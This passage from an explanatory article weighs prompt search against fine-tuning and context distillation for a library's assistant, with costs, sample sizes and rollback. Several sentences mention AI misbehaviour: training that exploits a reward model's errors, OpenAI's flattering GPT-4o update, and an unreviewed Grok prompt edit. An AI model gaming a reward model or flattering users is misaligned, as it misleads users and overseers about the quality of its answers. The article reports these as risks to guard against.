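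Alternating between training and prompt search put some of the learning into the prompt, so the weights had to change less. At the same score, the KL divergence from the original model was up to 70% lower than with training alone. This seems to have left the model better able to learn a new task. After ordinary training on mathematics, a model barely improved when it was then trained to find articles, while a model trained with the alternating method learned the new task nearly as well as the original model did.

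The drawback of the alternating method is that the weights and the prompt come to depend on each other. On the program task, the resulting model scored 43.1% with its own prompt and 25.1% without one. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 38.1% without an optimized prompt. Anyone using the alternating method therefore has to store, test and replace the weights and prompt together.

One experiment came closer to learning from preferences. An AI judge scored answers to medical questions against written criteria, and the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model reached 77.9% with the alternating method and 74.6% with training alone. But such scores for single answers are easier to learn from than patrons' choices. The judge also scored every attempt, while the library's patrons provide only 10 comparisons a day and could not judge hundreds of thousands of attempts. The library would need a reward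 model in their place, and training and prompt search could both exploit its errors.

### Training a prompt into the weights

Once a search has found a good prompt, further training can teach the model to behave as if the prompt were there. This is called context distillation. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a version with two copies of the model, a teacher that is given the prompt and a student that isn't.

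1. The student answers a request without the prompt.
2. At each token of that answer, the teacher calculates which tokens it would have considered likely, given the prompt.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

For a request x, a prompt s and a student's answer y, the loss is the sum over the answer's tokens of

KL(p_student(next token | x, y so far) ‖ p_teacher(next token | s, x, y so far))

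Suppose an answer can begin either with a numbered step or with a sentence. The teacher, which sees prompt B, begins with a numbered step 90% of the time, and the student does so 30% of the time. The loss at that token is

0.3 log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.1) = 1.03

If training raises the student's share of numbered steps to 80%, the loss falls to 0.04. No one has to compare responses for this training, so the library could use all 6,000 requests it receives in a month.

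After distillation, the operator no longer pays to process the prompt with every request, and the space it took up is free for other text. This can matter with optimized prompts because they can get long. The one Tiwari and colleagues print for the program task grew from about 50 words to several hundred, mostly warnings about particular mistakes.

After a prompt is distilled into the model's weights, the operator can no longer read or edit the instruction, and some of its effect may be lost. When Tiwari and colleagues distilled one of their prompts instead of training on the task's scores, the model did better than with prompt search alone but well below the alternating method. Imitating a prompted model doesn't give the student direct information about which answers are right.

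Facts are better kept out of the weights. Mazzawi and colleagues, who convert prompts into weight changes by direct calculation, gave a small model lists of invented paired items. The model recalled every pair when the list was in the prompt. After the list was converted into weight changes, it still recalled every pair for lists of up to four, but only 91% for a list of 32. Recall got much worse when the questions had a different format from those used in the conversion. The library's opening hours change and its patrons phrase questions in many different ways, so the hours should stay in the prompt or in a database that the assistant can consult.

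### The library's decision

The choice depends first on access to the weights. If a library rents a closed model whose owner doesn't sell training, it has to work through the prompt, either by choosing a system prompt or by using a rewriter like BPO's. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the best prompt can depend on how the operator uses the model's responses. If the library plans to generate several answers and show only the best one, it should compare its prompts the same way.

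Even with access to the weights, the library should use prompt search, because its 300 comparisons are enough to choose between two prompts but probably too few to train a reward model.

With 30,000 comparisons, training becomes realistic. Comparing two prompts gains little from so much data, because 30,000 choices are enough to detect a win rate as low as 50.8%, a difference too small to matter to patrons. A reward model can keep learning from the extra choices, particularly about how the best answer varies with the request. Buying the comparisons from crowd workers would cost the library about $18,000, so it should first check how much changing the prompt can improve the answers.

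#### One kind of request or many

A single prompt works best when the same instruction helps with most requests. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, studied when this holds. They trained a model to write system prompts and scored each prompt by another model's accuracy. If a test uses K questions with M answers to each, the differences in score between prompts have two sources:

expected variance in scores ≈ average of p(1 - p) / (KM) + variance in the prompts' true accuracy

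Here p is the chance of a correct answer to a given question under a given prompt. The first term is variation due to luck, which more answers reduce. The second is the real difference between prompts, which the search is meant to find.

Prompt search worked on tests of following instructions, where the real differences between prompts were large. It made no progress on 30 competition mathematics problems, where different problems favoured different prompts, so the prompts' effects cancelled out in the average. When the search used only the two problems on which the prompts differed most, it found a prompt that also helped on other mathematics tests.

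The same cancellation could happen at the library if patrons preferred B for renewals and A for opening hours. A search for one prompt might find almost no difference between the two, so the library should test the two kinds of request separately. With 150 comparisons for each, it could detect win rates of about 61% or more.

This works for two or three kinds of request. With fifty, the library would have only six comparisons for each, so it would need a method that learns from the text of the request. Both a trained model and a rewriter can do that. Cheng and colleagues compared BPO with an optimizer that finds one prompt per category of task. In more than half of the categories, the optimizer's prompts led to worse responses than no optimization. One prompt for summarizing had become a question about the advantages and disadvantages of "this technique", whatever the text was about.

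The argument is similar for patrons with different tastes. Storing two prompts and letting the patron switch between them requires almost no resources, while separate weights for each taste must be trained, tested and stored. If the preferred style depends on both the patron and the request, a trained model that is given a note about the patron's taste becomes more attractive.

#### What a longer prompt costs

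If the library pays $1 per million tokens of prompt text and its final prompt is 1,000 tokens long, 200 requests a day would add 73 million prompt tokens a year, at a cost of $73. Distilling the prompt into the weights would cost more in staff time alone.

At 50,000 requests a day, the same prompt would cost about $18,000 a year, and distillation would be worth considering. A 100-token prompt would cost a tenth as much, so the operator should first try shortening the prompt and let patrons compare its outputs with those from the original.

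#### When the model changes

A company that rents out a model can update or withdraw it. The library could then give its prompt to the new model the same day, but the prompt may not have the same effect. Dingler cites a study of two 2023 versions of GPT-4, three months apart, in which the older version was right 84% of the time and the newer one 51% on the same task. However, the prompts that Gao and colleagues found using a model with 4 billion weights also improved a related model with 30 billion.

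The library can't transfer trained weights to a different model. It would have to train the new model on its old comparisons, which would be between responses that the new model might never write. With either method, it would need about 300 new comparisons, a month's worth, to check the result. If it changed models every six months, it would spend a sixth of its time on that check.

If the library trains a model with open weights and runs its own copy, nobody can withdraw that copy. But a newer model with a good prompt may soon beat an older one with expensive training, so the library should test that option before it trains again.

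#### Undoing a mistake

The librarian can restore an old prompt in minutes. Restoring old weights takes longer if the operator has to load another copy of the model. OpenAI needed about a day to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update. The difference is smaller for a library that trains a LoRA adapter, because removing the adapter restores the original model.

A bad edit can also break a prompt quickly. Dingler describes how, in May 2025, one unreviewed change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok put politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and requiring a review of every change. The library could ask a second librarian to approve each edit and test it on 20 saved questions, which would still take less than an hour.

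### Facts that would tip the choice

The library now has 300 comparisons, 200 requests a day and a fairly narrow task, so it should search for a prompt. Learning how much room for improvement the best prompt leaves would be the most useful next step. Librarians could write ideal answers to 100 new requests, and patrons or paid annotators could compare these with the assistant's answers without knowing which is which.

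If the librarians' answers win only 55% of the time, even perfect training would bring little benefit. If they win 80% of the time, the best fix depends on why. If the assistant gives wrong return dates, it needs a connection to the catalogue, because neither a better prompt nor training on preferences would give it the due date of a particular book. If the assistant often ignores an instruction already in its prompt, or if the right style varies in ways that no short instruction captures, the case for training is much stronger.

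The library could then combine the methods at little extra cost. It would keep the winning prompt in place while collecting the larger set of comparisons, so that people judged the kind of answers the assistant gives, and it would train with the same prompt. After training, it should search for a better prompt again. On the task of finding articles, Tiwari and colleagues raised an already trained model from 16.4% to 19.3% by running GEPA on it. The final comparison should include the original model with its best prompt, since the library would go back to that if the training wasn't worth its cost.
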